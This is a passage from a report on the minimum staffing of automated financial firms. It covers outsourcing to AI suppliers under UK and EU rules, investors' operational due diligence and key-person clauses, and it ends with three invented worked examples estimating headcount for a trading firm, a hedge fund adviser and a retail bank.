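In August 2025, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau accused Synapse of failing to keep adequate records and ensure they matched the banks'. It proposed a $1 penalty, which would make customers eligible for compensation from a fund of penalties paid by other companies. The Federal Reserve had ordered Evolve in June 2024 to improve its oversight of fintech partners, though it said the order was separate from Synapse's bankruptcy.

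More staff at the apps would not have solved the problem if those staff had relied on the same ledger. The banks needed their own up-to-date copy of the ledger so that they could compare customers' balances with the money in the account every day. Software can compare them in seconds, and one or two people could investigate the differences. In September 2024, the FDIC proposed requiring banks with such accounts to have continuous access to the records and reconcile them daily. In the UK, payment and e-money firms have had to reconcile customers' money every business day since May 2026.

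A largely automated firm that relies on another company's ledger should keep a copy that its own staff can read. It should also rehearse what its staff would do if the supplier's staff all left without notice.

### AI providers as suppliers

Paying a company to run software can be outsourcing, although giving a task to software is not delegation to a person. UK and EU rules define outsourcing as an arrangement in which a supplier performs a process, service or activity that the firm would otherwise undertake itself. A lender that sends loan applications to a supplier's model and acts on the results has outsourced much of its underwriting. A lender whose staff use a chatbot to edit emails is buying a standard service, which the stricter rules for important functions will rarely cover. If a lender downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, no supplier is doing the work, but the lender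 must still test the model.

Lawyers generally advise firms to assume the existing rules apply. Herrington Carmichael's *FCA Approach to AI* tells firms that rely on other companies' AI services to comply with the FCA's rules on outsourcing and operational resilience. Addleshaw Goddard also thinks these rules can cover AI.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers digital and data services that a supplier provides on an ongoing basis, so it includes a hosted AI model whether or not using the model counts as outsourcing. A financial firm must keep a register of its technology contracts and assess whether it depends too heavily on one supplier. For important functions, it also needs the right to inspect the supplier and an exit plan. Each firm must give someone the job of monitoring these contracts or make a senior manager responsible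 for it, except for the smallest firms and some that follow a simplified regime.

DORA also puts the most important technology suppliers under direct supervision once the European authorities designate them, as Pinsent Masons explains. The authorities designated the first 19 in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Bloomberg. The list includes no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

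The UK has a similar regime for "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The House of Commons Treasury Committee wanted the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, according to JD Supra's *UK Treasury Committee Report Expresses Concern Over Current Approach To AI*. In April the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, complained that the regime's powers were "sitting unused", The Star reported.

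The Treasury designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties in July. In November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None of the nine is a specialist AI developer. Microsoft and Google do supply AI models, but the regulators oversee only the specific services that matter to the whole financial system. The regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of this oversight (Financial News, 2026, *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers*).

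Even after a supplier is designated, the financial firms that use it are still responsible for investigating it, managing the risks and planning for failures, according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*.

The FCA's October 2026 warning about a risk of "overreliance" on AI providers, reported by O'Hanlon, therefore concerned a duty that firms already had. LawFuel advises firms to have evidence ready that they meet the FCA's expectations. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) had already warned that firms could face enforcement if they cannot show how they tested and oversaw a supplier's model. MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026) reports that, after consulting around 140 firms, the FCA called it a "challenge" for a firm to assess suppliers'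 use of AI against its own risk framework.

### The work that a bought-in model adds

UK financial firms know much less about the AI they buy than about the AI they build. In a 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 24% of firms reported deep knowledge of suppliers' systems, while 77% reported deep knowledge of their own (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Most firms (81%) relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. Suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated most important, up from 35% in 2024. Only about 100 firms completed the survey (凤凰网, 2026, *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*), but the gap in knowledge is too large to dismiss.

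A supplier's assurance can show that a model works in general, but it is much weaker evidence that the model treats a particular lender's self-employed applicants fairly, because the supplier has probably never seen their applications. The lender's own staff have to test that, and retest it when the model changes. They may also struggle to get the information they need. Mills expects AI to make financial firms dependent on suppliers with market power over their core operations, and a lender with six employees has little chance of negotiating special inspection rights with one of the world's largest technology companies.

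Suppose a supplier updates its model six times a year and the lender spends 80 hours testing each update, for a total of 480 hours. Checking a sample of decisions takes ten hours a week, or 520 hours a year, and managing contracts, handling incidents and planning for leaving the supplier take another 200. This adds up to 1,200 hours a year, about 70% of one employee's working year of 1,700 hours. If the model replaces five underwriters, it saves 8,500 hours, or 7,300 after subtracting this work, but if it replaces only half an underwriter, it saves 850 hours, 350 fewer than the lender spends overseeing it.

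The lender also needs a plan for an outage. A bank with 200 underwriters could process some loans by hand while its model was down, but a firm that has dismissed its underwriters can only stop lending or switch to another model. A second model from a different supplier would keep the business running, but the firm would have to test both. If the two suppliers rent computers from the same cloud company, a failure at that company could stop both models. In the UK survey, three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported.

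Firms could also outsource some of this work. A specialist could test each update once and sell the results to fifty lenders. Each lender would still have to check that the tests suited its own customers and decide what to do about any failures, but its staff might spend 20 hours on each update instead of 80.

### How much human labour disappears

Outsourcing reduces a firm's own staff much more than it reduces the total amount of human work. Suppose an asset manager with 12 employees hands the work of eight to an administrator and a compliance consultancy. The suppliers can do it with six full-time equivalents because they spread their specialists across many clients. The manager keeps four employees and needs another half-time employee to check the suppliers. Its own staff falls from 12 to 4.5 (more than 60%), while total labour falls from 12 to 10.5 (about an eighth). If the suppliers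 then automate the work and need only two people, total labour falls to 6.5, nearly half below the original 12.

Managing funds through fewer, larger companies that share staff does not necessarily reduce total staffing. After many small Irish funds moved to larger managers, the Central Bank of Ireland's surveys showed fewer companies with more staff each. Multiplying the number of companies by their average staffing gives about 1,150 full-time equivalents in 2019 and 1,480 in the 2022 review, an increase of nearly 30%. The regulator was demanding more resources at the time, so the increase does not show that shared management is inefficient.

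Surveys of employers have not yet found a large fall in total labour from AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment at their firms over the previous three years, and on average the executives expected it to cut jobs by 0.7% over the next three. The survey covers all industries and is from early 2026, so it may understate what newer agents can do in routine financial work. Even so, a financial firm that has shrunk from 50 employees to five has probably not eliminated 45 people's work. Measuring the actual reduction would require counting the hours that its administrator, compliance consultants, host or partner bank and AI suppliers spend on its business.

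## What institutional clients and trading partners expect

An asset manager that outsources its bookkeeping and compliance monitoring may need only two or three people for its licence, but a pension fund may still refuse to invest with it. Institutional clients such as pension funds, endowments and insurers invest large sums on behalf of other people, and they check a manager's staff, controls and service providers before investing. This check, called operational due diligence, is separate from their assessment of the manager's strategy, so a manager with excellent returns can fail it.

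### Why a pension fund may demand more than the law

Pension trustees have their own legal duties. Under ERISA, the US law on private-sector pensions, they must act with the care and skill of a prudent person familiar with such matters, and they are personally liable for losses if they do not. Under the UK's Pensions Act 1995, trustees who hand investment decisions to a fund manager are not responsible for its mistakes if they took all reasonable steps to satisfy themselves that it had the right knowledge and experience and was working competently. As with the similar test for senior managers, trustees need evidence that they took those steps. A fund manager's licence is only part of that evidence, because it shows that the firm met a regulator's minimum standards, possibly many years ago.

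The Institutional Limited Partners Association (ILPA, 2021) represents investors in private equity funds. It encourages these investors to ask sensitive questions because they are fiduciaries, which means they have a legal duty to put someone else's interests first.

Trustees cannot easily inspect an algorithm, because the manager won't hand over code that a competitor could copy, and few trustees could judge it anyway. Past returns are also weaker evidence than they look. Suppose a strategy beats cash by an average of 5% a year, with a standard deviation of 10%. The standard error of its average return after T years is 10% divided by the square root of T, so it takes 16 years for the average to reach two standard errors, the usual threshold for ruling out luck. Few new managers have a record that long, so investors look at the people and controls instead.

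A pension fund also loses little by turning down a thinly staffed manager. If it puts $20m with a two-person manager that earns two percentage points a year more than the next best choice, it gains $400,000 a year. If the thin staffing adds two percentage points to the annual chance of losing the whole investment through fraud or an operational failure, the expected loss is also $400,000 a year, which cancels the gain.

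### Madoff's fund

Investors became much stricter about these checks after Bernard Madoff's fraud collapsed in December 2008. Madoff's New York firm had told clients that their accounts held about $65bn, but almost none of it existed. Clients lost at least $17bn of the money they had paid in.

Most managers leave their clients' assets with an outside custodian, but Madoff's own brokerage supposedly made the trades, held the shares and sent out the statements, so clients had no independent record to check the statements against. Madoff's auditor, Friehling & Horowitz, worked from a small suburban office and had one active accountant, who later admitted that he had not done proper audits. Aksia, which advises institutions on hedge funds, discovered how small the auditor was and told its clients not to invest. The SEC had examined Madoff's firm several times and missed the fraud, which helps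 explain why investors do not rely on regulators alone.

Madoff's firm employed well over a hundred people, and in 2014 a jury convicted five former employees, including two programmers whose software had helped produce false records. An independent custodian would probably have protected the clients, but more employees would not have. The case therefore supports outside checks, which a very small firm can buy, much more strongly than it supports a large staff.

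### Operational due diligence step by step

The process usually starts with a questionnaire. The Alternative Investment Management Association (AIMA, 2025), which represents hedge fund managers, added more than 100 questions to its standard questionnaire, revised the existing ones on outsourcing and technology risks, and moved questions about fund directors into the main document. Managers that trade by model must also complete a separate module on models and systematic trading, according to AIMA's *CTA, Quant Funds*. ILPA's private equity questionnaire covers succession planning, key persons, the team and the alignment of its interests with investors'. It dates from November 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released, so investors who want to know about AI agents may have to add their own questions.

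AIMA's *Due Diligence Questionnaires* describes the questionnaire as an early step that investors use to plan further questions and cross-check information from other sources. The investor's analysts then typically read the fund's accounts, its contracts and the manager's compliance manual. They contact the administrator, auditor and custodian directly, because a dishonest manager could forge a letter from any of them. They also visit the office, interview staff and ask to see how a payment leaves the fund.

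At many institutions, the operational team can veto an investment even if the investment team likes the strategy. AIMA's *Emerging Manager Survey 2026* (2026), run with the prime broker Marex, found that managers need 7.5 months on average to get from a first meeting to an investment. The table shows answers that would typically pass and answers that could well lead to a veto. The answers reflect common practice, which some investors apply more strictly than others.

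| Check | Acceptable answer from a small firm | Answer that risks a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Two people approve each one, and at least one of them does not trade | The founder can move money alone |
| Custody | An independent custodian or prime broker holds the assets | The manager or a related company holds them |
| Valuation | An outside administrator values the fund using independent prices | The person who picks the investments also sets their prices |
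| Audit | The auditor has a good reputation and other fund clients | The auditor is unknown and tiny |
| Compliance | A named officer has enough time, with help from a consultant | The founder checks his or her own trades |
| Absence | At least two people can stop the system and reduce its positions | Only the founder knows how |
| AI | The firm has a written policy, keeps logs and has tested the off switch | Staff use personal AI accounts and nobody keeps records |

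In *Agents on the Org Chart*, published by Institutional Investor, Angelo Calvello imagines a $2bn hedge fund that shows a pension fund an organisation chart with three AI agents, each reporting to a human. One agent drafts trade ideas, another monitors risk against limits, and the third reconciles positions and drafts client reports.

An investor should ask who supervises each agent and who can edit its instructions. If the chief investment officer supervises all three agents, or can edit the risk agent's instructions, the firm has no real segregation of duties. Two people could separate the duties if one supervised the trading agent and the other supervised the two agents that check it. But when the second person goes on holiday, the first cannot take over without checking their own trades, so the firm also needs a third person or an outside company that can step in.

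Outside administrators are now close to standard among private fund managers. Cambridge Associates, which advises institutions on their investments, conducts 200 to 300 reviews of these managers a year. Its *2025 Private Investment Operational DDQ Analysis* (2026), based on questionnaires from managers, found that the share with an outside administrator rose from 65% in 2018 to 87% in 2025. The four largest accounting firms audited 64% of the funds, and well-regarded mid-sized firms audited another 20%. Only 38% of managers used an outside valuation agent, though the figure was 81% among managers of private credit, whose loans rarely have a market price.

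Compliance is the clearest case of clients asking for more than the law requires. Some US private fund advisers are exempt from full registration with the SEC and do not have to appoint a chief compliance officer. Cambridge Associates still expects them to follow best practice, including written procedures and help from established consultants. About 60% of the exempt advisers it reviewed used an outside compliance consultant, compared with 89% of the registered ones.

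The average number of investment employees per compliance employee ranged from 5 to 34 across fund types. At any of these ratios, a firm with three investment staff would need less than one full-time compliance employee, so it can combine the compliance job with other non-investment work.

### Key-person clauses

A key-person clause names the people whose judgement the client is paying for. In a private equity fund, if those people die, leave or stop giving the fund most of their time, the manager usually has to stop making new investments until the investors agree to let them resume. In a hedge fund, the clause more often lets investors withdraw early or requires the manager to tell them what has happened.

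If a sole founder has a 5% chance each year of dying, leaving or becoming too ill to work, the chance that this happens during a ten-year fund is 40%. Suppose the fund adds a second founder with the same, unrelated risk. If either founder can run the fund alone, the chance of losing the leadership it needs falls to 16%, but if the fund needs both, that chance rises to 64%.

An automated investment firm's system can keep trading for a while without the founder, but somebody has to repair it and adapt it to changes in the market. If only the founder can do this, the firm depends on one person more than a conventional firm with three experienced portfolio managers does. An investor may reasonably ask a second employee to change a setting, restart the system and close a position while the founder is out of the room. The investor may also want a right to withdraw if the firm replaces its main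 model, since this changes the strategy much as a new portfolio manager would.

### What investors ask about AI

In *Artificial Intelligence Usage Governance and Compliance* (2026), Cambridge Associates says its reviewers want managers to formally approve each new AI tool, limit the information staff can enter, train staff and audit how they use the tools. The paper describes three hedge funds. One gives staff access to AI through a central platform after they complete compliance training, and another records staff prompts. The third lets staff use personal ChatGPT and Gemini accounts for investment work with no policy, safeguards or monitoring, though it could fix most of these problems without hiring anyone.

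Cambridge Associates recommends that managers' policies require human review of all AI output, which could be expensive for an automated firm. If a firm's agents produced 400 trade proposals, reconciliations and client messages a day, and each took three minutes to review, the firm would need 20 hours of review a day, or four reviewers with six productive hours each. The requirement makes sense for a fund whose analysts use a chatbot to summarise documents, but at a firm that runs on agents, a person would have to check every task. Such a firm would have to persuade the investor to accept automatic limits and a review of samples instead.

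Mercer, another investment consultant, advises investors in *Moving Beyond the AI Pitch* to check that a manager has clear accountability and adequate staffing for its AI, and to find out which parts of the AI come from suppliers. It does not suggest a number of staff, but 57% of the managers it surveyed had between one and five full-time employees dedicated to AI in the investment team, so a small firm with two such people would not look unusual.

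Surveys of investors' attitudes are small, and many of the organisations behind them have something to sell:

- AIMA's *Charting the course* surveyed 150 managers and only 18 investors in the first half of 2025. It found that 29% of the investors, about five institutions, already put specific questions about generative AI in their questionnaires, and another 29% expected to start that year. It also found that 60% would be more likely to choose a manager that spent a meaningful part of its budget on generative AI.
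- In AIMA and Marex's 2026 survey, 58% of 50 investors wanted managers to use AI where it was useful but did not consider it a deal-breaker. Another 34% did not treat AI as a core consideration, and 8% expected managers to use it.
- Financial Investigator's *Nickel* (2026) reports research by Nickel, a digital asset manager that sells funds to institutions. It found that 86% of institutional investors and wealth managers would be comfortable with AI in digital asset investment, subject to human oversight, and 1% would be uncomfortable. The article gives no sample size.
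- The software company Clearwater Analytics surveyed 178 investment professionals, according to Mitra (2026), in *Asset managers face tougher AI due diligence from allocators*. Nine in ten expected investors to scrutinise managers' use of AI more closely over the next three years.

None of these results shows how many investors would accept a manager with three employees and fifty agents. Nickel's 86% is the closest, but those respondents approved of AI under human oversight, which could take one person at some firms and ten at others.

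Investors also have few AI-run managers to compare. Mercer's *AI is boosting asset managers' investment operations* (2026) found that 5% of 131 managers gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades. NEPC, another consultant, surveyed more than 230 managers in the first half of 2026 for *The State of AI in Institutional Investing* and found none that relied on AI for final investment decisions. Computer models have chosen trades at some hedge funds for decades, so many respondents were probably thinking only of newer AI. NEPC also surveyed 45 of its clients and found public pension funds markedly more conservative than private wealth firms in their own use of AI.

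JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网. Only 2% of the firms in the Bank of England and FCA's 2026 survey gave AI agents a high degree of autonomy. A trustee who chose an AI-run manager would therefore be making an unusual choice and would have to defend it if it went wrong.

### Staff and break-even assets at small hedge funds

AIMA and Marex's survey of 180 managers is the best recent evidence on how many people small hedge fund firms employ. Marex sells services to these firms, so it benefits from presenting the sector as healthy, but it has no obvious reason to distort their headcounts.

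| Assets managed | Average employees, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Less than $100m | 6.1 |
| $101m to $249m | 8.6 |
| $250m to $499m | 12.9 |
| $500m to $1bn | 18.6 |

The average staff of firms with less than $100m has grown slightly from 5.5 employees in 2022, even though more than two-thirds of these firms now use AI. AIMA attributes the growth partly to investors' expectations about governance and controls.

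These firms need $57.4m of assets on average to break even, compared with $82.9m for all the managers in the survey. AIMA's 2017 survey of 135 managers put the average at around $86m (Patron, 2017, *Smaller hedge fund firms are doing well*). The $82.9m average is up from $70.1m in 2024, and AIMA attributes the increase more to investors' demands than to inflation.

The cost of extra staff can be estimated from management fees. Managers with less than $100m charge an average of 1.36%, which brings in about $780,000 a year on $57.4m of assets. That is about $128,000 for each of 6.1 employees, to cover salaries, offices, data and all other costs. A two-person firm with the same cost per head would break even at about $19m of assets. In practice it would need more, because the cost of data and legal advice does not fall in proportion to staff.

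In the same survey, 54% of investors said they would consider a fund with less than $50m, and another 18% would consider one with $50m to $99m. The most common barrier to investing, named by 86%, was concern about operational due diligence, poor administration or a lack of transparency. That figure does not measure how many managers investors reject, or how often thin staffing is the problem. Most of the 50 investors were funds of funds or family offices, which can generally take more risks than a public pension fund.

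### Prime brokers, auditors and insurers

Firms that trade only their own capital, such as XTX, have no clients, but they still need other companies to do business with them. A prime broker lends a trading firm money and securities, settles its trades and usually holds its assets. A broker that gives a client access to an exchange must control the risk from the client's orders, so it has good reason to ask how the client runs its algorithms.

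The futures industry trade association FIA (2017) published a template of questions for brokers to ask such clients. The questions closely follow the EU's rules on algorithmic trading, including the requirement for two monitors, but FIA designed them for use in any country. A trading firm in Chicago could therefore have to promise its broker a second monitor that American law doesn't require. The template is optional, and most answers are yes or no, so its effect depends on how carefully the broker checks them.

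Archegos, which managed the fortune of the investor Bill Hwang, shows why brokers care about firms without clients. It built very large positions with borrowed money and misled its banks about them. When it collapsed in March 2021, the banks lost more than $10bn, including about $5.5bn at Credit Suisse. A broker can lend a firm less, demand more collateral or refuse its business, but it usually cannot order the firm to hire people.

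Prime brokers also introduce hedge funds to investors. In the AIMA and Marex survey, 30% of investors found new managers this way, up from 22% in 2024. If a prime broker considers a new manager badly run, the manager may therefore struggle to meet investors as well as to borrow.

Auditors want to know whether one person can both make a payment and record it. If so, they can examine more transactions, which makes the audit more expensive but does not force the firm to hire. They also need someone who can explain the valuations, though an AI agent could prepare the explanation. A human has to sign a letter confirming the information behind the accounts.

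Insurers affect staffing less directly. Directors' liability insurance pays legal costs and damages when someone sues a director personally. Experienced outside directors rarely serve without it, so a firm that cannot buy it may lose the independent directors its clients want. Directors still carry some personal risk, because FCA rules prevent firms from insuring against the regulator's fines. Theft insurance may also require specific checks, such as a second person's approval for large payments, and the firm may have no cover if it skips them.

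Some insurers prefer not to cover AI at all. In 2025, the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broad exclusion for AI-related claims under directors' and professional liability policies. If AI makes most of a firm's decisions, such an exclusion could remove most of the policy's value.

### Whether clients set the tighter limit

Small hedge fund firms employ about six people on average, while their licences require between one and three in most countries. Client expectations may not explain the whole difference, because some of the six are researchers and traders whom the firm would employ anyway. The survey does not show how many people firms hired only to satisfy investors.

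The due diligence checks imply a smaller number, about three people. A manager that outsources administration needs one person to run the investments, a second to control risk and payments, and a third to cover for the second. The second or third person can also handle compliance, with outside help. Ireland and Luxembourg already expect close to this number, but a single person can run an American adviser. Clients therefore probably determine the minimum staff for a small American manager of institutional money. They may add little to what an Irish manager already needs, unless they also want a larger research team.

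Institutional clients and trading partners do not set staffing requirements for robo-advisers, whose retail customers seldom ask who covers for the compliance officer, or for firms that trade only their own capital.

Institutional clients sometimes relax their requirements for a fund with good returns. Madoff offered very steady returns and charged no management fee, only commissions on the supposed trades, and many professional investors accepted arrangements that they would have rejected elsewhere. In 2008, the economist Stephen Brown and colleagues found that good performance attracted money to hedge funds with greater operational risk much as it did to other funds. Investors may have become more careful since then. Renaissance closed its most successful fund, Medallion, to outside investors, so it no longer has to meet their demands for that fund.

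Few new AI-run managers have that kind of bargaining power. ESMA's *Artificial intelligence in EU investment funds* (2025) found that funds promoting their use of AI had not performed significantly better or worse than others, and that investors had recently been withdrawing money from them.

A low fee is a more realistic offer. If a manager with $57.4m of assets employed two people instead of six, at $128,000 each, it would save about $510,000 a year, or 0.9% of its assets, and could cut its fee from 1.36% to less than 0.5%. The investor would gain if having fewer staff raised the annual chance of losing everything by less than 0.9 percentage points. But nobody can measure so small a risk at a new firm. A trustee who accepts it saves the pension fund a little money every year but takes the blame if the manager fails.

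The investor can reduce the risk by using a managed account, in which it owns the assets, chooses who holds them and can cancel the manager's authority to trade. The manager then cannot steal the money or invent the balance, so the investor has less reason to insist on extra staff to prevent either. But only 16% of the investors in the AIMA and Marex survey preferred managed accounts for new managers, while 66% preferred an ordinary pooled fund. Some smaller investors find managed accounts too much work. The accounts also create administrative work for the manager, and AIMA lists them among the reasons small hedge fund firms have been hiring.

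## Counting the people needed: three worked examples

An asset manager whose licence requires one person may need three to satisfy a pension fund, and possibly more to get its work done, keep some jobs separate and cover illness. Calculating the smallest workable staff means listing the roles, finding the fewest people who may lawfully hold them, checking that those people have enough hours, and adding cover for absence. The three firms below are invented and most of the inputs are assumed, so the results are illustrations, not legal advice.

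### Combining roles

Finding the fewest people who can cover every role is the same as a mathematical problem called graph colouring. Each role is a dot, and a line joins two dots if one person may not hold both roles. Each colour stands for a person, and dots joined by a line must have different colours. The smallest number of colours needed to colour all the dots is the minimum number of people.

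Suppose a firm has five roles and these restrictions:

| Role | May not share a person with |
|---|---|
| Investment | Risk, compliance, settlement, internal audit |
| Risk | Investment, internal audit |
| Compliance | Investment, internal audit |
| Settlement | Investment, internal audit |
| Internal audit | All the others |

These roles need at least three people, because investment, risk and internal audit conflict with one another and must be held by different people. One person can invest, another can audit, and the third can handle risk, compliance and settlement. If the firm hires an outside auditor, two people are enough. If it keeps its own auditor and a client insists on separate people for risk and compliance, it needs four.

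A firm may need more people than the number of roles in its largest group that all conflict with one another. Suppose five roles form a ring, and each conflicts only with its two neighbours. No three roles all conflict, but two people can't cover the ring. They would have to alternate around it, and because five is odd, one of them would end up with two neighbouring roles. Finding the minimum number of people becomes very hard with hundreds of roles, but a small firm has perhaps a dozen and can work it out on paper.

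Colouring also assumes that anyone can do any job. Computer scientists study a more realistic version, the workflow satisfiability problem, which is to determine whether the available people can carry out every step of a process when each person may do only some of the steps. *Solving the Workflow Satisfiability Problem using General Purpose Solvers* (2021) uses the example of a purchase order at a company with eight employees. Each step has a list of employees who may do it, and whoever signs for the goods may not also countersign. At a financial firm, examinations and regulatory approvals determine who is on each list. If the person who handles risk, compliance and settlement in the five-role example fails to get approval for compliance, the firm needs a fourth person or a replacement.

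A minimum staffing requirement in a licence adds a different kind of restriction. *The Bi-Objective Workflow Satisfiability Problem and Workflow Resiliency* (2015) describes "counting constraints", which require at least a given number of people for a set of steps. Ireland's minimum of three full-time equivalents for a fund manager works this way, and it applies even if two people could divide the roles without conflict.

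### Hours and absence

A lawful division of roles may still leave someone with 60 hours of work a week. The examples assume that an employee works about 1,750 hours a year. For case handlers, the examples count only six productive hours a day on 220 days, or 1,320 hours a year.

Some posts need someone on duty at all times. Each one takes 24 × 365 = 8,760 hours a year, or about five people working 1,750 hours each. Two such posts need ten people, even if nothing happens at night.

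A team of five has almost no slack when it covers one seat around the clock. The scheduling software company Soon starts with 261 weekdays for an employee in Ireland and subtracts nine public holidays, 20 days of leave, eight of sickness and three of training. The remaining 221 days come to 1,715 hours. For the UK, Soon estimates 1,692 hours, which gives 5.18 people per seat, or six when rounded up. Five people can manage with a little overtime, but if one resigns, each of the other four has to work 2,190 hours a year, or 42 hours every week with no holidays.

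The simplest way to test cover in a small team is to remove each person in turn and see whether the others can do everything that cannot wait. Internal audit usually can wait, so the auditor in the five-role example could take over risk for a week, but someone else would then have to audit that week's risk work.

### A firm that trades its own money

The first firm uses algorithms to trade UK shares on the London Stock Exchange with its own capital. It has a licence from the FCA, a prime broker that settles its trades and an outside accountant. The exchange is open for eight and a half hours a day, about 253 days a year. Research and software repairs take 2,400 hours of human work a year, and compliance, reconciliation and checks on suppliers take another 1,000.

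UK rules require both the trader in charge and an independent risk monitor to watch the algorithms. The example assumes that nobody switches between the two roles, because someone who trades on Monday might be reluctant to question the same positions on Tuesday. Each role therefore needs its own deputy.

| Source of the floor | Calculation | People |
|---|---|---|
| Work machines cannot do | 3,400 hours ÷ 1,750 = 1.9 | 2 |
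| Licence | Two directors | 2 |
| Accountability | One person for trading, one for compliance | 2 |
| Supervision | Two seats, each with a deputy | 4 |
| Clients and trading partners | No clients; the broker wants two people it can reach | 2 |

The supervision requirement sets the firm's minimum staff at four, which is just enough to do the work. The two people on the trading side have 3,500 hours in total, but monitoring takes 2,150 hours and research takes 2,400. They must do about 1,050 hours of research while monitoring, which the rules allow if they respond to alerts. The two people on the risk side have 350 spare hours.

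Better research software would not reduce the total, but longer trading hours would increase it quickly:

| Trading hours | Hours per seat each year | People per seat | Total staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours a day, 253 days | 2,150 | 2 | 4 |
| 23 hours a day, five days a week | 5,980 | 4 | 8 |
| Round the clock, every day | 8,760 | 5 | 10 |

The firm could manage with three people during London hours if it paid another company to supply the risk monitor. Two would work on the trading side, and one would handle compliance and check the supplier. Three would also be enough if the regulator and the broker accepted one deputy for both seats.

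XTX has over 250 employees, more than 60 times as many as the invented firm. Monitoring probably explains less than half of the difference, since staffing even ten pairs of seats round the clock would take only 100 people. XTX also has to keep its price forecasts better than its competitors'. The invented firm has little more than one person's time for research, so it might operate lawfully for years and still lose money.

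### An asset manager with pension fund clients

The second firm is a New York adviser that runs a $300m hedge fund for American pension funds. It invests in the shares of large companies, which are easy to price and sell. An outside administrator keeps the books, a custodian holds the assets, and a consultant helps with compliance.

Strategy, risk control, supplier checks and meetings with investors take 3,000 hours of human work a year. The firm's AI agents produce 400 trade proposals, reconciliations and messages a day. People check 5% of them at three minutes each, which takes an hour a day, or 250 hours a year.

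| Source of the floor | Calculation | People |
|---|---|---|
| Work machines cannot do | 3,000 ÷ 1,750 + 250 ÷ 1,320 = 1.9 | 2 |
| Licence | No minimum above one | 1 |
| Accountability | A compliance officer, who may be the owner | 1 |
| Supervision | An annual compliance review | 1 |
| Clients | One person invests, one controls risk and payments, one provides cover | 3 |

The firm needs three people to meet its clients' requirements. If it managed money only for rich individuals who didn't ask about staffing, it could operate with two.

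The three employees could check about a third of the agents' output before the firm needed a fourth person. But if one pension fund's policy required human review of everything, as Cambridge Associates recommends, the reviews would take 5,000 hours a year. The firm would then have enough work for 5.5 people, so it would have to employ six, twice the current number.

Expanding abroad could also double the headcount. If the firm set up its own management company in Ireland to sell funds across the EU, it would need about three more people there, because staff working full-time in New York could hardly fill those posts too. It could avoid most of this hiring by paying a host manager that already has an Irish licence. The New York staff might then stay at three, although one of them would have to make time to deal with the host.

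The effect would be smaller if the firm did its own bookkeeping. If the administrator's work took 2,600 hours a year, bringing it in-house would raise the minimum number of people needed to do the firm's work from two to four. The pension funds would probably object, because the firm would then be valuing its own fund.

AIMA and Marex found that hedge fund firms managing $250m to $499m employ 12.9 people on average, about ten more than the invented firm. Many of those firms still pay people to research companies, run operations and find investors, whereas the example assumes that agents do most of this work. Firms of this size can also afford more staff. At a fee of 1%, a $300m fund brings in $3m a year, or $1m for each of three employees. Most founders with that much revenue would hire another researcher long before any rule or client required one.

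### A retail bank with a million customers

The third firm is a UK bank with a million customers, each with one current account. It also offers overdrafts and small loans, has no branches and rents its core banking software.

Complaints are the easiest part of the bank's work to estimate. The FCA's *Aggregate complaints data 2025 H2* (2026) gives a rate of 3.7 complaints per 1,000 current accounts over six months, which implies 7,400 a year at this bank. The other figures in the table are assumptions. The most important are that each customer contacts the bank twice a year and that software resolves 80% of those contacts by itself.

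| Work | Cases that reach staff each year | Time per case | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer contacts | 400,000 | 8 minutes | 40.4 |
| Complaints | 7,400 | 2 hours | 11.2 |
| Suspected fraud and money laundering | 54,750 | 20 minutes | 13.8 |
| Debt, bereavement and other sensitive cases | 10,000 | 90 minutes | 11.4 |
| Management, engineering, finance, risk, compliance and audit | Not case work | | 30 |
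| Total | | | 106.8 |

The other requirements come nowhere near this total:

| Source of the floor | Calculation | People |
|---|---|---|
| Work machines cannot do | 106.8 full-time staff | 107 |
| Licence | Chief executive, finance chief, chair and compliance officer | 4 |
| Accountability | Heads of the bank, finance, risk, operations, compliance and audit | 6 |
| Supervision | A money laundering reporting officer and a loan reviewer, each with a deputy | 4 |
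| Institutional clients | None | 0 |

The workload determines the bank's minimum staffing. The bank needs 107 employees, plus a chair and other outside directors. It must have one person on duty at night for fraud and another for technical failures, but ten of the 107 can cover both roles. Segregation of duties is also easy with this many people.

The total depends heavily on how many contacts reach a person, and banks report very different figures. bunq's *Irish users trust bank-built AI nearly twice as much as generic chatbots* reports that the Dutch online bank's assistant fully resolves 84% of customers' queries, up from 70% in August 2025. EMARKETER's *Banks find AI's sweet spot* reports a range of 41% to 94% for routine enquiries, using data that the AI supplier Glia collected from 400 financial institutions. Monzo's *Annual Report 2026* reports that AI handles 62% of customer chats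 at the UK online bank and resolves 55% of those by itself, which works out to about 34% of all chats.

Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others:

| Change | Employees |
|---|---|
| None | 107 |
| 6% of contacts reach a person (the best result in Glia's data) | 79 |
| 16% reach a person (as at bunq) | 99 |
| 59% reach a person (the worst result in Glia's data) | 186 |
| 66% reach a person (as in Monzo's chats) | 200 |
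| Customers get in touch four times a year | 148 |
| A call centre handles the contacts that need a person | 70 |
| The bank opens a licensed subsidiary in Ireland | 111 |

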